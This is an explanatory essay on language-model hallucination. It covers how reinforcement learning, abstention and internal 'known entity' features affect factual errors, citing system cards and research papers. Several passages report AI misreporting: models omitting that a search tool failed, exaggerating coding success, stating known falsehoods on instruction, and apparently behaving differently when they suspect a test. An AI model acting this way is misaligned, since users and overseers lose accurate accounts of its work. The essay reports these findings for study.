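OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a harder test, made up of ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The gains were largest at the lowest reasoning settings, so they probably don't depend on longer reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

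A test built from old errors can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, but not the same ones. If the test is built from errors users flagged in the first model, the first model will do badly and the second will do well, although neither is more accurate overall. Narrowing makes this worse, because a narrowed model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. How much this affected the comparison depends on how many flagged errors came from Sol or models like it, and OpenAI says only that they came from its prior models.

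Hallucination hasn't declined steadily across Anthropic's recent models either. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 is more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also found that when Claude Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions without access to documents, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

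The company Artificial Analysis designed an independent test, AA-Omniscience, to expose this tradeoff. The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, but on the rest it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining. It therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of only about 13 out of 100. It led because it answered more questions correctly than other models, even though it rarely abstained.

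### Why these figures can't isolate RLHF

Successive models differ in size, pre-training data and reasoning, as well as in preference training. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of its pre-training data to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. Some tests let the model search the web, which can prevent a false statement without changing what the model would have said from memory. OpenAI published results for InstructGPT's base model and for the stage after SFT, but few companies do this.

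To isolate the effect of RLHF, a developer would have to train copies of one SFT model with different rewards and test them all without search. Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama 3.1, but their two rewards were based on whether answers were correct, not on human preference. Without documents, the model was wrong on 63.3% of questions when the reward treated abstentions as errors and on 20.5% when it didn't. The choice of reward can therefore greatly change the error rate even when the training method stays the same, which may explain why hallucination has increased in some released models and decreased in others.

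### Is the tendency removed or held back?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept, and followed how the features affected one another.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises a name, features that represent known people switch them off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises his name and says basketball. It doesn't recognise Michael Batkin, an invented name, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model says it doesn't know.

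The researchers tested this account by turning on the known-person features for Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he plays chess. It had no information about him before or after the change. It could already invent a plausible answer, and only its default response had stopped it from doing so.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference, because recognising a name isn't the same as knowing a particular fact about the person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default. If they are right, such errors should be most common for people and topics that are covered in a model's training data but not in much detail.

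This evidence comes from a few examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports something similar in Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have features that respond to whether the model recognises a film, city, song or athlete. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about things it knew, and turning up the "known" feature made it answer questions about things that didn't exist.

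The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training as a chatbot, yet changing them affected the chat model's refusals. Post-training therefore seems to link a signal the base model already had, for whether something is unfamiliar, to declining to answer. This would explain why a modest amount of post-training can make a model abstain much more often. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their model, when told to answer every question, was about as accurate as before its training.

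A model can also answer confidently when it is unsure, and Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" of this in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. More knowledge wouldn't fix either problem, because both lie in how the model reports what it knows.

OpenAI's tests of Astra also cover false statements about the model's own work. One test sets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that the tool had failed. In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into claiming work they hadn't done, Sol's final reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's.

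Astra still makes overstated claims in more ordinary work. OpenAI had it repeat 54,218 internal coding tasks, and an automatic monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of them, down from 19.5% for Sol. The flags cover several kinds of fault, and OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples. Astra's written reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra is more honest in such cases, the 13.6% figure would understate how often it misbehaves in everyday use.

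### When the model knows the facts and still gets it wrong

Abstention helps only when the model can tell that it lacks a fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make even when they have the facts they need. In one example, the model is told that a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and it must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because so much of its training text links him to relativity.

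Their explanation is that a common association competes with the one that the question requires. In simplified form, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly

(frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct one) × (confidence in the wrong answer / confidence in the right one)

Here each confidence is conditional on the model following the corresponding association. If the confidences are equal and the misleading association is 20 times as common in the training text, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the right one.

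The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the question doesn't change the two candidates' relative plausibility. Under that assumption, frequency must determine the answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid the error if its training text often discussed the two associations together, because it may then have learned which one matters in a given context. The formula describes how these errors could arise, but it doesn't predict how often they will.

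To measure them, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. The researchers tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. When the models had to choose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When asked about the deciding facts separately, the models often answered correctly even where they had chosen the wrong scientist.

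A second test used 500 everyday choices. One was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk" because the distance is short, although the car has to be at the car wash. DeepSeek made 182 mistakes, Claude 81, GPT 44 and Gemini 18.

Most people would call the car-wash answer a mistake in reasoning rather than a hallucination, and the models couldn't abstain because they had to pick one of two options. But the test with scientists shows a limit of training a model to admit ignorance. Einstein and Fermi are both famous, so a model that says it doesn't know by default, except when it recognizes a name, can still make the error. Sharpening could make the error more frequent, as it does with misconceptions, if the model already favored the common association.

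### What holding back costs

In the best case, abstention costs very little. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model abstained on about half of the questions. Its error rate was 49 points lower than the older model's, and its accuracy was only two points lower. If the two models differed only in how often they guess, about one in 25 of the answers the newer model withheld would have been right. This comparison is rough because the models also differ in knowledge. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

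The trade is less favourable when a model is unsure but often right. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and Anthropic reports that its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two models know about the same amount, the extra answers were right slightly less than half the time. They would still be useful to someone who can check them, but the older model would be better for anyone who can't.

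A model can also have a low error rate while leaving many questions unanswered. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of a set of multilingual factual questions, the lowest rate of the models compared, and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. The summary calls this well calibrated. If the rest were right, the model answered only about 33% of the questions correctly, and 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. To find out how many of the "Unsure" replies were unnecessary, a tester would have to make the model answer those questions too.

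Suppressing false statements can also lead a model to give empty answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to their instruction to reward humility. One of Chen and colleagues' models similarly learned to avoid errors by writing only safe generalities.

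Fiction is a harder case, because a story consists of statements that aren't true. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's InstructGPT data, far more than the tasks on which OpenAI measured how often the model made things up. One sample prompt is a request for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. A reward that penalises unsupported claims would be useless for that prompt, and might push the model towards vaguer stories with fewer names, places and events. A developer can avoid this by applying the reward only to factual requests, but many requests mix fact and fiction. A historical novel needs invented conversations and real dates, so the model has to distinguish the sentences a reader will take as fact from the rest.
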